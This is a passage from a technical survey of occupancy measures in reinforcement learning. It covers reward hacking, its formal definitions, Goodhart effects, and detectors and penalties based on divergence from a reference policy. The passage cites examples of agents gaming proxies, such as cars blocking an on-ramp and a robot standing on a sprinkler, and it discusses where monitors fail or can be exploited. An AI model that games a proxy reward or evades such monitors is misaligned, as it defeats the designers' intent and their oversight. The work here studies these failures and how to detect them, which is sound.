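Thorstad discusses another of their experiments, in which an agent learned to open chests with keys. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. He doubts that we can infer much about more capable systems from such results, because broader training leaves less room for a goal to misgeneralize. He also reports that when he suggested hoarding keys to the language model GPT-4o, it explained why that would be a mistake. The argument from breadth is partly right, since each new environment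 adds inequalities that can shrink the cone, but the cone shrinks only along the dimensions in which the environments differ. CoinRun's levels varied in layout and obstacles but never separated the coin from the end of the level. GPT-4o's answer is weaker evidence, since an agent can describe a game's purpose correctly and still have learned to pursue something else in it.

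## Order, memory and whole trajectories

An occupancy measure does not record the order in which an agent visits states. Agents with very different habits can therefore have the same occupancy measure, and collecting more data on how they divide their time will not tell them apart.

### Two agents with the same occupancy

Suppose a hall connects two rooms, A and B. An agent starts each run in the hall, picks a room, spends one step there, returns to the hall and picks again. An alternating agent tosses a coin to pick its first room and then switches rooms on every trip. A specializing agent picks its first room the same way but returns to that room on every trip.

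On any trip, each agent is equally likely to head for A or B, so the two agents have the same occupancies at every discount factor. At γ = 0.99, each spends 25.1% of its time in the hall choosing door A, 25.1% in the hall choosing door B, and 24.9% in each room.

Because return is linear in occupancy, the two agents earn the same return under every reward function of states and actions, and the same cone of rewards is compatible with both. Either agent could raise its return by favoring one room if that room gave more reward, so an analyst who assumes optimality will conclude that both agents value the rooms equally. This does not show whether an agent needs to visit both rooms in the same run. The alternating agent might be a courier that carries packages from one room to the other, in which case locking either door would stop its work, whereas the same lock would affect the specializing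 agent in only half of its runs.

The average also hides differences between runs. If the reward is 1 for each step in room A and 0 elsewhere, the alternating agent's return in a single run is 0.251 or 0.246, depending on the coin, while the specializing agent's is 0.497 or 0. Both average 0.249. If A were dangerous instead, the same occupancy could come from an agent that enters it briefly in every run or from one that stays out of it in half its runs and keeps returning to it in the other half.

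### Policies with memory

The hall looks the same on every trip, so both agents have to remember which room they visited last. The policies discussed so far were memoryless, or Markovian, meaning the probability of each action depended only on the current state. A policy with memory can use the whole history of the run.

For every policy with memory, some memoryless policy has the same state-action occupancy. In *On the Occupancy Measure of Non-Markovian Policies in Continuous MDPs*, Laroche and Tachet Des Combes (2023) note that textbooks have reported this equivalence for decades for countable sets of states and actions, and they extend it to continuous state spaces.

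In the finite case, the construction is the division that recovers a policy from its occupancy, applied to the occupancy μ of the policy with memory. To see that the resulting memoryless policy also has occupancy μ, note that the environment has no memory even if the agent does. However the agent chose its action at step t, the next state depends only on the current state and that action, so

Pr(sₜ₊₁ = s) = Σ P(s | s′, a′) Pr(sₜ = s′, aₜ = a′), summed over s′ and a′.

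Multiplying both sides by (1 − γ)γᵗ⁺¹, summing over t and adding the share of runs that start in s gives the Bellman flow constraints. The occupancy μ therefore satisfies them, and by Syed and colleagues' theorem, any such μ is the occupancy of the policy that the division yields. In the hall, this policy tosses a coin on every trip. It uses no memory, but it has the same occupancy as the alternating and specializing agents.

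The slip example shows why this matters for safety. Suppose an agent with a clock stays in s1 until step 100 and then always slips to s2. At γ = 0.99, it spends 0.638 of its discounted time in s1. A memoryless agent that slips with probability 0.0057 at every step has the same state-action occupancy. An analyst who assumed Boltzmann-rational errors would conclude that the agent with the clock prefers s1 and occasionally makes a mistake, even though it was certain from the start to slip.

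Occupancy at a single discount factor therefore cannot show whether an agent uses its history. Comparing occupancy across discount factors sometimes can, because a memoryless policy gives the same ratio μ(s, a)/μ(s) at all of them. The agent with the clock has an implied probability of slipping of 0.0057 at γ = 0.99 but 0.0094 at γ = 0.999, so its policy cannot be memoryless. The comparison doesn't reveal any use of history in the hall, because the ratio there is one half at every discount factor.

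An agent gains nothing from memory if reward depends only on the current state and action, but it can gain a great deal if the objective concerns what happens within a single trial. Hazan and colleagues' exploration objective is the entropy of the average occupancy. All three agents in the hall score the same on it, because each divides its time evenly between the rooms on average. *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration* (2022) instead considers the expected entropy of the visits in a single trial. Over four trips, the alternating agent always divides its visits evenly, for an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two rooms. The agent that tosses a coin every time averages 0.78 bits, and the specializing agent scores 0. The paper proves that deterministic policies with memory are sufficient for the single-trial objective and that memoryless policies generally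 fall short. It also proves that finding the best policy with memory is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

### The trajectory distribution

To keep the order of events, we need the trajectory distribution, which gives the probability of each whole sequence of states and actions. Write τ for a sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, and so on, and hₜ for the history up to and including sₜ. Then

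Pr(τ) = d₀(s₀) Πₜ π(aₜ | hₜ) P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ).

The starting distribution and the transition probabilities belong to the environment, and only the factors π(aₜ | hₜ) belong to the agent. (When two policies run in the same environment, the environment's factors cancel in the ratio of their trajectory probabilities, which makes the KL divergence between trajectory distributions easy to compute from action probabilities.)

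The trajectory distribution determines the occupancy measure, since we can count the discounted visits in each sequence and average them. The reverse holds if the agent is known to be memoryless. In that case, dividing the occupancy of each state-action pair by the occupancy of its state gives the agent's action probabilities in every state it visits. Together with the environment, these fix the probability of every sequence.

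A compromise is to compute a separate distribution of visited states for each run. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, calls this a "bag-of-states" measure. One bag per run is enough to distinguish the alternating agent from the specializing one, whose bags each contain a single room. But a run that visits A and then B has the same bag as one that visits B and then A. Similarly, an analyst can't tell whether a language-model agent ran tests before or after editing code without also keeping a timeline of its visits.

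### Objectives that depend on order

Suppose each run consists of two trips and the designer wants the agent to visit A first and B second. Let x be the reward for a trip to A, y the reward for a trip to B, and g the discount between the trips. This sequence earns x + gy. It beats two trips to A, which earn x + gx, only if y > x. It beats two trips to B, which earn y + gy, only if x > y. These conditions cannot both hold, so no reward on states and actions makes "A, then B" the best sequence, whatever the discount factor.

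Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, study this limit in general. They consider three types of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories of a fixed length. For each type, they prove that some environments have tasks that no reward function of the current state, action and next state can express. They also give polynomial-time algorithms that determine whether a suitable reward exists for a given task and environment, and construct one if it does.

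A reward can also fail to express a task that doesn't depend on order. One of their examples has two states with two actions each, and the designer accepts every deterministic policy except the one that takes the second action in both states. A reward that makes the three acceptable policies optimal must make both actions optimal in each state, so it makes the forbidden policy optimal too. The task becomes expressible if the acceptable policies may earn different returns, as long as each earns a higher return than the forbidden one. The designer can then assign a lower reward to the second action in both states.

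Abel and colleagues use counterexamples, which show that a type of task contains inexpressible cases but not how common they are. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for three narrower classes: tasks with several objectives, tasks involving attitudes to risk, and "modal" tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. A designer who prefers the alternating agent's steady return to the specializing agent's all-or-nothing return has a preference about risk. Expected reward in A cannot express this preference because both agents have the same expected return.

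These results also limit what an analyst can learn from inverse reinforcement learning. An analyst who looks only for rewards on states and actions will usually find some that fit the agent's behavior, even if its real objective, like the courier's, has another form.

### Adding history to the state

The standard remedy is to enlarge the state until it contains whatever part of the history matters. In the hall, recording the last room visited is enough. The single state "hall" becomes three: hall at the start, hall after A, and hall after B. After A, the alternating agent always chooses door B and the specializing agent always chooses door A. The total variation between their state-action occupancies rises from zero to 0.49.

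A reward can also depend on the record. Rewarding entry into B when the last room was A expresses the courier's objective as an ordinary reward on states and actions. Everything that holds for occupancy measures therefore still holds, including the linearity of return, the flow constraints, and the existence of an optimal memoryless policy. That policy is memoryless only with respect to the enlarged state, so the agent, or the system around it, still has to keep the record.

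The more history the state includes, the more states there are and the less data there is for each. Recording whether the agent has been to A takes one bit and at most doubles the number of states. Recording the last k rooms splits the hall into up to 2ᵏ states. Recording everything makes each history a separate state, and before its twentieth trip the agent could have visited the rooms in any of 2¹⁹ (524,288) sequences. A thousand rollouts of twenty trips contain 20,000 choices in the original hall state, which is enough to estimate one probability well. But they contain only a thousand choices on the twentieth trip, and if the agent always picks between the two rooms with equal probability, nearly all of those choices will follow a history that appears only once.

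Abel and colleagues give this growth as a reason to focus on rewards without history. They mention alternatives including temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens eventually, always or until something else happens, and reward machines. A reward machine tracks which stage of a task the agent has reached and gives rewards accordingly. This keeps the record short, but someone has to decide in advance which events count.

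That decision is hard to make when the goal is to learn what an unfamiliar agent wants. If an agent behaves differently because it saw a certain password fifty steps earlier, recording only the last room visited will not reveal this. Finding that behavior doesn't depend on the recorded events is no evidence about whether it depends on unrecorded ones. Recording everything requires more data, and considering rewards that may depend on the full history makes it harder to choose among possible objectives. Such a reward can favor exactly what the agent did at each point, so every deterministic agent looks optimal for some reward of this kind.

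### The learning path

Each training update changes the policy, and usually its occupancy measure, so training follows a path through the set of possible occupancy measures. This learning path describes how behavior changes between updates, whereas a trajectory describes what happens within one run.

Nkhumise, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Exploration in RL*, measure the length and direction of this route. They save the policy after every update, collect rollouts from each saved policy, and use the rollouts to estimate the transport distance between successive occupancies. The estimate needs only a distance between states, such as the number of moves between two grid squares, because it treats two actions as similar when the agent takes them in similar states.

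Their first measure, the Effort of Sequential Learning (ESL), is the total length of the path divided by the direct distance between the initial and final occupancies:

ESL = Σₖ W(μₖ, μₖ₊₁) / W(μ₀, μ_N),

where μₖ is the occupancy after k updates, N is the number of updates and W is the transport distance. An ESL of 1 means that training took the shortest route, as if the algorithm had known the final policy and simply copied it. The Optimal Movement Ratio (OMR) is the share of the path's length that comes from updates that bring the occupancy closer to the final one, which the definition assumes to be optimal.

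For example, suppose the two states are one unit apart, and training in the slip environment takes the occupancy of s1 from 0.2 to 0.7, back to 0.5 and then to 1. The path has length 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1.2 and the direct distance is 0.8, so the ESL is 1.2 / 0.8 = 1.5. The two increases move toward the final policy and make up 1.0 of the 1.2 units, so the OMR is 0.83.

Most of the experiments used a five-by-five grid in which the agent had to get from one corner to the opposite one. With dense rewards, the reward at every step depended on the distance to the goal. With sparse rewards, the agent lost 0.04 per step and received 1 at the goal. In a stochastic version with dense rewards, each move went in the intended direction 80 percent of the time. Nkhumise and colleagues compared methods that explore differently. UCRL2 uses optimistic estimates for actions it has little data on. PSRL repeatedly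 samples a plausible model of the environment and acts on it. SAC and DQN train neural networks, and Q-learning keeps a table of estimated action values. The results in the table are averages over 40 training runs.

| Algorithm | ESL, dense | OMR, dense | Updates, dense | ESL, sparse | ESL, stochastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, random exploration | 6.27 | 0.61 | 672 | – | – |
| SAC | 9.26 | 0.58 | 980 | 27.8 | 445 |
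| DQN | 12.4 | 0.54 | 161 | 137 | 458 |
| Q-learning, no exploration | 15.5 | 0.53 | 176 | – | – |
| PSRL | 23.2 | 0.52 | 34.1 | 73.2 | 55.4 |
| UCRL2 | 47.2 | 0.49 | 60.7 | 73.3 | 198 |

With dense rewards, PSRL reached an optimal policy in the fewest updates, but SAC, which made many small changes, took a much more direct path. Update counts alone don't show this difference. For Q-learning with decaying exploration, ESL was lowest on the small grid with dense rewards and highest on a fifteen-by-fifteen grid with sparse rewards, as expected if ESL reflects task difficulty.

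The agent in the top row of the table explores entirely at random and wanders all over the grid, yet it has the lowest ESL. This is because ESL follows the policy that the algorithm has learned so far, and Nkhumise and colleagues observe that this policy hardly changes until the agent has discovered the best actions. ESL therefore measures how much the learned behavior changes during training, and is a poor guide to how widely the agent searches its environment.

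They also trained SAC and another neural-network method, DDPG, on Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must build up momentum to climb a hill. The paths were 1,619 times as long as the direct distance for SAC and 1,881 times as long for DDPG, as measured by ESL. With only five runs each and a standard deviation of 500 for DDPG, this difference is weak evidence that SAC is more efficient. The OMR, computed from each update to the end of training, stayed near 0.5 for most of training and rose only near the end. Nkhumise and colleagues conclude that the early updates were purely exploratory and unrelated to improving the policy.

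That conclusion is too strong, because the distance to the final occupancy doesn't measure lost reward. If rewards change by at most L per unit of distance, two policies' normalized returns differ by at most L times the distance between their occupancies, so policies that are close together must earn similar returns. But policies can also earn similar returns when they are far apart. For example, a five-by-five grid has 70 shortest routes between opposite corners, and the two that follow opposite edges are equally good even though their state distributions are four squares apart. An update that replaced a poor route with one of these could remove all the lost reward while moving the agent away from the route it eventually settles on.

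### Noise in the path

Estimation error is a more practical problem. In a stochastic environment, two batches of rollouts from the same policy rarely match, so the estimated distance between them is positive. A policy that had stopped changing would still appear to move a little at every update, and over thousands of updates these false movements add up in the path length. Nkhumise and colleagues' bound on this error grows in proportion to the number of updates.

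Data from Nkhumise and colleagues show the effect. In the stochastic grid, SAC's ESL fell from 849 with one rollout per policy to 445 with six and 428 with nine. They took this as a sign that about six rollouts were enough, and the stochastic results in the table use six. But their preprint also includes a smaller experiment with ten training runs and 500 rollouts per policy. In that experiment, SAC's ESL was 98 instead of 445, and DQN's was 104 instead of 458. UCRL2 went from second best of the four algorithms to worst, with an ESL of 293, while PSRL remained the best at 73. Some of the reordering may come from the small number of runs, particularly since only 32 percent of UCRL2's runs and 24 percent of DQN's succeeded in the six-rollout experiment. Even so, the stochastic rankings are not reliable, apart from PSRL's lead.

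### What the path leaves open about aims

The learning path shows how an algorithm reaches a policy, but it is poor evidence of what the resulting agent optimizes. The dense and sparse rewards both favor taking a shortest route to the far corner, yet DQN's ESL was 12 under one and 137 under the other. A long or winding path can therefore reflect how much guidance the reward gives during training, even when the final objective is the same.

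An efficient path can also lead to a bad policy. Both measures are calculated without the reward function and use the final policy as the target. If an agent trained on a proxy reward moved steadily toward a policy that exploits a flaw in the proxy, its ESL and OMR would both be close to 1. An analyst would need another point of comparison, such as the occupancy of a policy that people already trust, to find that the agent was moving toward the wrong policy.

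The method also assumes memoryless policies, so it can miss changes in how an agent uses its history. An update that turned the alternating agent into the specializing one would change every run from its second trip onward, but would not lengthen the learning path.

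## Detecting reward hacking from a change in visited states

A shift in an agent's occupancy during training may mean that the agent is getting better at the task or that it has found a flaw in its reward. To detect reward hacking from such shifts, we need to know when an agent can hack a proxy reward and how much its occupancy must change when it does.

### When a proxy is safe to optimize

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write R for the true reward and R̃ for the proxy. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

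J(π, R) > J(π′, R) and J(π, R̃) < J(π′, R̃).

Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If the set contains no such pair of policies, the rewards are unhackable, and raising the proxy return never lowers the true return.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 to the owner, but the proxy leaves out the kitchen. These rewards are unhackable if the robot never randomizes, because any plan with a higher proxy reward gains at least 1 from the attic and bedroom, which offsets the most it could lose by leaving the kitchen dirty. If the proxy leaves out the bedroom as well, the rewards become hackable, because the robot earns more proxy reward for cleaning only the attic than for cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which is worth more to the owner.

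Even the proxy that omits only the kitchen is hackable once the robot can randomize. Suppose a robot that always cleans just the kitchen switches to tossing a coin, cleaning just the attic on heads and nothing on tails. Its average return rises from 0 to 0.5 under the proxy but falls from 1 to 0.5 under the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that, on the set of all policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every pair of policies the same way or if one of them gives every policy the same return.

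Return is linear in occupancy, so the only part of a reward that affects which policy earns more is its projection onto the directions in which occupancy can move without breaking the flow constraints. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) measures the angle θ between two rewards after this projection and shows that it is zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies the same way. If a and b are the projected true and proxy rewards, scaled to length 1, and θ is above zero, then a small move in the direction b − a raises the proxy return and lowers the true return, each in proportion to 1 − cos θ. This move is available from any policy that takes every action with positive probability, because such a policy can move a little in any direction the flow constraints allow.

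Considering only good policies doesn't help, because the policies within a small margin of the best proxy return still include some that can move in every direction, so the same argument applies. But for any finite set of policies and any true reward, Skalse and colleagues prove that there is an unhackable proxy that is not constant and ranks the policies differently from the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that this theorem also requires that the policies' occupancies do not all lie on a single line. They do in the slip example, so any two rewards that are not constant there either agree on the ranking of every pair of policies or disagree on every pair.

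The definition is too strict for detecting reward hacking because it would classify almost every proxy as hackable. It also treats both directions of disagreement between proxy and true reward alike. A dishwashing robot could in principle earn little proxy reward and a great deal of true reward by solving climate change, but Skalse and colleagues note that it is very unlikely to discover this while learning to wash dishes. They call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked.

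### Correlated proxies

Under a more practical definition, reward hacking occurs when the proxy is reasonable to begin with but optimizing it makes things worse than they already were. *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) described reward hacking informally, as good performance on the proxy reward but not on the true one. Its revision, *Correlated Proxies*, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, made the idea precise.

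Draw states and actions from the occupancy measure of the reference policy, and let σ and σ̃ be the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards over these draws. The correlation between the two rewards is

r = E[ (R(s, a) − J(π_ref, R)) (R̃(s, a) − J(π_ref, R̃)) ] / (σ σ̃).

The proxy is a correlated proxy if r is positive. It is hackable if, in addition, a policy π̃* that maximizes the proxy return earns less true reward than the reference policy:

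J(π̃*, R) < J(π_ref, R).

The threshold is therefore the reference policy's true return. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition to prove that a corrected reward is no longer hackable. The paper calls the definition less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues.

The traffic simulation shows how a correlated proxy can fail. In ordinary driving, average speed drops when traffic jams, so it is a sensible proxy for short commutes. But when Laidlaw and colleagues trained cars on average speed with no penalty, the cars blocked the on-ramp and the true reward fell to about −57,400, compared with −2,280 for the reference policy.

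A simplified version with invented numbers shows why the correlation gave no warning.

| State | Share of time under the reference policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-flowing traffic | 60% | 1 | 1 |
| Congestion | 39.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Blocked ramp | 0.1% | −3 | 2 |

The correlation between the two rewards is 0.95 because they agree in the states where the reference policy spends 99.9 percent of its time. A policy that always keeps the ramp blocked raises the proxy return from 0.60 to 2 and lowers the true return from 0.60 to −3. If the reference policy blocked the ramp 1 percent of the time, the correlation would be only 0.61. The proxy therefore looks more trustworthy the less often the reference policy blocks the ramp.

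The same problem affects rewards learned from data. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if a learned reward's mean squared error on the reference policy's visits is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance there, its correlation with the true reward is at least 1 − ε. Accuracy on those visits says little about places the reference policy hardly ever goes. (The size of the shift in occupancy can be combined with r to limit the damage, as a later section explains.)

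### Why hacking moves occupancy

If the true reward lies between 0 and 1, true return cannot fall by more than the total variation distance between the two policies' occupancies. A hack that lowers true return by 0.4 must therefore shift at least 40 percent of the agent's time to different state-action pairs, whatever the true reward is.

This guarantee depends on the range of the true reward. Suppose ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, but a chemical spill gives a reward of -1,000. If the agent spends an extra 0.1 percent of its time in spills, its return falls by about 1, which is the most it could otherwise earn. So when the true reward has rare extremes, a catastrophic hack may change occupancy only slightly.

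The guarantee also doesn't explain why training on a proxy should lead to a harmful part of the occupancy polytope. Karwowski and colleagues explain this with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one when it becomes a target. They picture training as a path of steepest ascent on the polytope, always moving in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest. The path may cross the interior at first, but then it follows the boundary.

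Suppose an agent chooses among three tasks at every step. The proxy reward is 1 for task A, 0.8 for B and 0 for C, while the true reward is 0.4 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. The possible occupancies form a triangle. If the agent starts by dividing its time equally among the tasks, steepest ascent takes it along the following path.

| Point on the path | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Proxy return | True return |
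|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.600 | 0.467 |
| C reaches zero | 0.556 | 0.444 | 0 | 0.911 | 0.667 |
| End | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.400 |

At first the agent replaces C with A and B, which raises both the proxy return and the true return. Once it has stopped doing C, it can raise the proxy return only by replacing B with A, and each replacement lowers the true return.

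With the starting policy as the reference, this is reward hacking under the correlated-proxy definition, because r is 0.68 and the true return ends below its starting value. If A were worth 0.6 in true reward, the true return would rise from 0.533 to 0.778 and then fall to 0.6. Karwowski and colleagues would still count that fall as a Goodhart effect, but it wouldn't be reward hacking, because the true return would end above its starting value.

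The path ends at a corner of the polytope, so a tiny change in the proxy can produce completely different behavior. If the proxy gave a reward of 0.81 for A and 0.8 for B, the agent would end up doing only A. If the reward for A were 0.79 instead, the agent would do only B and earn the highest possible true return. Hacking can therefore appear suddenly. Skalse and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which both rewards rose together until the true reward abruptly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. The occupancy measure would probably jump too in such a case.

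Karwowski and colleagues ran about 30,000 small experiments to see how common the effect is, using grid worlds, branching trees and randomly generated environments. For each pair of random rewards, they used one as the true reward and blended the two in different proportions to create proxies. As they increased the pressure to optimize the proxy, the true return rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments. Because the rewards were random, we can't infer from this figure how often proxies that people design will fail, but the experiments show that the effect can occur without a specially constructed environment.

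### Stopping before the drop

The designer can also use this geometry to decide when to stop training. Suppose the designer doesn't know the true reward but knows that its angle to the proxy is at most θ. If a step in occupancy makes an angle φ with the proxy, its angle to the true reward is at most φ + θ, so the step raises the true return whenever φ + θ is below 90°. Training can therefore safely continue until φ for the next step reaches 90° − θ.

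In the three-task example, the angle between the rewards is about 47.5 degrees, so the limit for φ is 42.5 degrees. The first stretch of the path points along the projected proxy, so φ = 0. The second stretch has φ = 79 degrees, which is above the limit, so the rule stops training when C reaches zero, where the true return peaks.

Karwowski and colleagues prove that their early-stopping method avoids the Goodhart drop. It did so in all their experiments, but lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average. Some loss is unavoidable because the method must avoid the drop for every possible true reward within the angle θ. In the example, it would stop at the same point even if the proxy were perfectly accurate and every remaining step were an improvement.

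The rule is hard to apply in practice. The designer must already have a limit on how wrong the proxy is, which is largely what an alarm is meant to detect, and training a neural network does not follow the path of steepest ascent through occupancy space. Laidlaw and colleagues avoided both difficulties by testing an ideal version of early stopping. They trained agents on the proxy and then picked the iteration with the highest true reward, which a designer without access to the true reward could not do. In a pandemic simulator, this raised the median true reward from the reference policy's −12.26 to −9.18. In traffic, the median rose only from −2,280 to −2,240, and in the glucose simulator it was slightly worse than the reference policy's. In those two environments, training seems to have produced little or no initial improvement for early stopping to preserve.

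### Testing occupancy as a detector

Laidlaw and colleagues tested whether occupancy can reveal hacking in the March 2024 version of their paper. They used the traffic simulator and three other environments:

- In a tomato-watering grid world, the agent could step onto a sprinkler square from which every tomato appeared to be watered.
- In the glucose simulator, the proxy put the cost of treatment ahead of the patient's health.
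- In the pandemic simulator, the agent set the level of lockdown, and the proxy left out the political cost of some decisions.

They divided every training run into ten segments and counted a segment as reward hacking if the agent earned more proxy reward but less true reward than the reference policy. For each segment, they also recorded two KL divergences between the trained policy and the reference policy. The first was between the policies' occupancy measures, which they estimated with a discriminator. The second was between the policies' action probabilities, averaged over the states the trained policy visited.

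They scored each divergence by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of hacking segments that an alarm catches against the share of honest segments it wrongly flags, as the alarm's threshold varies. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen hacking segment has a larger divergence than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that some threshold separates the two groups perfectly.

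| AUROC | Tomato grid world | Traffic | Glucose | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupancy KL | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Action KL | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

Occupancy KL detected reward hacking better than action KL in all four environments. The difference was largest in the glucose simulator, where action KL ranked the wrong segment first in 21 percent of pairs and occupancy KL did so in 1 percent. These scores come from the first version of the paper. The appendix to the revised version gives full results for every penalty strength but no detection scores.

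The experiment supports the idea that hacking changes state occupancy, but it probably makes detection look easier than it would be in practice. The scores pool segments from all training runs, most of which included a penalty on one of the divergences. A strong enough penalty prevents hacking and keeps the divergence small, while a very weak one does neither. Pooling these runs gives a detector many easy comparisons.

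The traffic results show how easy hacking can be to detect. Laidlaw and colleagues tested three KL penalties, one on actions and two on occupancy, at 13 strengths each. Of the 39 median true rewards at the end of training, 19 were below −45,000, and the other 20 were between −2,300 and −1,250. Hardly any policies ended up in the range where hacking is difficult to recognize. In the glucose simulator, true reward changed more gradually with penalty strength, so the score of 0.99 there is stronger evidence than the 1.00 in traffic.

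Pooling may also favor occupancy KL over action KL. Two of the three penalties directly limited occupancy divergence, so runs that avoided hacking because of those penalties would have low occupancy KL even if their actions had changed a lot. Pooling could instead put occupancy KL at a disadvantage, because an agent trained against a detector may learn to exploit the detector's errors. Scores for the unpenalized runs alone would give a fairer comparison.

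In the traffic, glucose and pandemic environments, training began from the reference policy, so every run started with almost no divergence and no hacking. Both tend to increase as an unpenalized run continues. A detector that only counted training updates might therefore do well, and would be a useful baseline for judging how much occupancy data improves detection.

AUROC also doesn't depend on how common hacking is, but the usefulness of a detector's alarms does. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of hacking segments and wrongly flags 10 percent of honest ones. Nine out of ten alarms are correct if half of all segments involve hacking, but only about one in twelve is correct if one segment in a hundred does.

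### False alarms

An agent that finds a much better way to do its job will also visit different states. In the three-task example, the policy that does only B earns the highest possible true return, and the policy that does only A is the hack. Both have a total variation distance of 0.667 from the starting policy, and their KL and chi-squared divergences from it are also equal, so no threshold on any of these measures can separate them.

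Occupancy works better when the reference policy already does roughly the right thing. Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate this with the tomato grid world. The reference policy and the best policy both spend most of their time watering tomatoes, while the hacking policy stays at the sprinkler, so the best policy is closer to the reference in occupancy. But if the reference policy waters only a few nearby tomatoes, a detector could also flag an agent that learns to water the whole garden.

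The detection experiment may have included few such cases. Many of its honest segments probably came from runs where a penalty kept the agent near the reference policy. A harder test would include agents trained directly on the true reward, whose occupancies can change a lot for good reasons.

An alarm can also result from a failure unrelated to the reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines a similar reversal for errors in a model of the environment. An agent trained in a faulty simulator may prefer the policy that does worse in reality, even though its reward function is correct. If the agent then visits unexpected states after deployment, the designer might waste time correcting the reward instead of the simulator.

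### Hacks that the state description hides

The analyst also has to choose which features of the environment count as the state, and omitting a relevant one can hide a hack. Suppose the state description for the tomato grid world records how many tomatoes the agent perceives as watered but not where the agent is standing. The sprinkler hack then looks like perfect watering. If the reference policy also keeps nearly every tomato watered, the two policies have almost the same occupancy under this description, even though the hacking policy has stopped watering the tomatoes.

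A description of traffic that covers only the highway would show faster cars but not the queue on the ramp. Leaving out features or merging states can reduce the divergence between two policies but never increase it. With a coarser description, the bound on lost reward holds only if the true reward depends only on what the description includes.

Including every feature also causes problems, because extra features add differences unrelated to the true reward and make the divergence harder to estimate. In the glucose simulator, Laidlaw and colleagues found that an occupancy penalty worked better when the discriminator did not see the patient's full history. It also worked better when the discriminator saw only the glucose readings than when it saw everything. They chose what to show the discriminator knowing that the true reward depended mainly on the patient's condition. An analyst who knows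 less about the true reward will find it harder to decide what to leave out, especially when the agent is a language model, because its states include long passages of text.

Even a complete description of the current state can fail to reveal a hack that depends on the order of events. For example, a courier could earn its proxy reward by visiting both rooms without ever carrying a package between them.

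### Setting up an alarm

An alarm needs a reference policy, a description of the state and a threshold. The reference policy should be good enough that large departures from it deserve attention, and it should run under the same conditions as the new agent. If the analyst compares this year's traffic agent with last year's human drivers, a rise in the number of cars could set off the alarm even if the agent drives exactly as people do. The reference policy must also be free of the hack, since an agent that copies the hack from the reference will not diverge from it.

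Finding a threshold is harder. A sensible first step is to compare two separate batches of rollouts from the reference policy. Any divergence between them is estimation noise, so a threshold below that level would constantly trigger false alarms. The four environments differ in their states and in how much behavior varies, so a threshold that worked in one may not work in another.

The bound on lost reward gives a threshold that catches every serious hack, provided that the analyst knows the range of the true reward and measures occupancy exactly. If the true reward lies between 0 and 1, an alarm set at a total variation of C catches every loss of C or more. This threshold is usually very cautious. In the three-task example, the hack lowers the true reward by 0.067, so the alarm must be set at 0.067, but the best honest policy has a total variation ten times as large and would also trigger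 it. A higher threshold would allow more improvement, but the analyst would need examples of honest and hacking behavior to choose it, and labeling those examples requires some knowledge of the true reward.

Distance alone cannot distinguish improvement from hacking, so the analyst should also check which states account for the higher proxy reward. The proxy is known and return is linear in occupancy, so each state contributes its change in occupancy multiplied by its proxy reward. In the simplified traffic example, suppose a trained policy spends half its time in free-flowing traffic and half with the ramp blocked. Its proxy return rises by 0.898, with free-flowing traffic contributing −0.1 and the blocked ramp 0.998. The entire gain therefore comes from a state that the reference policy visits only 0.1 percent of the time. The high correlation between the two rewards is almost no evidence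 about that state, so a person should look at what happens there before trusting the improvement.

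## Action-distribution penalties compared with occupancy penalties

A designer can discourage changes in an agent's behavior during training, instead of relying on an alarm to detect them afterward. To do this, the designer subtracts from the reward a penalty that grows as the agent's policy moves away from a reference policy. The usual penalty compares the two policies' action probabilities, while an occupancy penalty compares how often they visit each state. An exact formula relates the two penalties, and at γ = 0.99 the occupancy penalty can be up to 100 times as large as the usual one.

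### The usual penalty

Let π be the policy in training and π_ref the reference policy. In a single state s, the KL divergence between their action probabilities is

k(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) log( π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ).

The action KL, written A, is the average of k(s) over the states that the trained policy visits:

A = Σₛ μ(s) k(s) = (1 − γ) E[ Σₜ γᵗ k(sₜ) ].

Training with an action-distribution penalty maximizes J(π, R̃) − λA, the proxy return minus a coefficient λ times the action KL. A larger λ keeps the agent closer to the reference policy.

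This penalty is popular because it takes little computation. At each step of a rollout, the training program looks up the probability that each policy gives to the action the agent took. The difference between the logarithms of these probabilities is an unbiased estimate of k(s), so there is no need to run the reference policy in the environment or estimate how often it visits any state. In the slip example, where p is 0.001 for the reference policy and 0.01 for the trained one, the estimate is −0.009 when the agent stays in s1 and 2.303 when it slips, for an average of 0.014. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the same calculation for language models, where the penalty applies to every word fragment although the reward usually arrives only at the end.

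### How the two penalties are related

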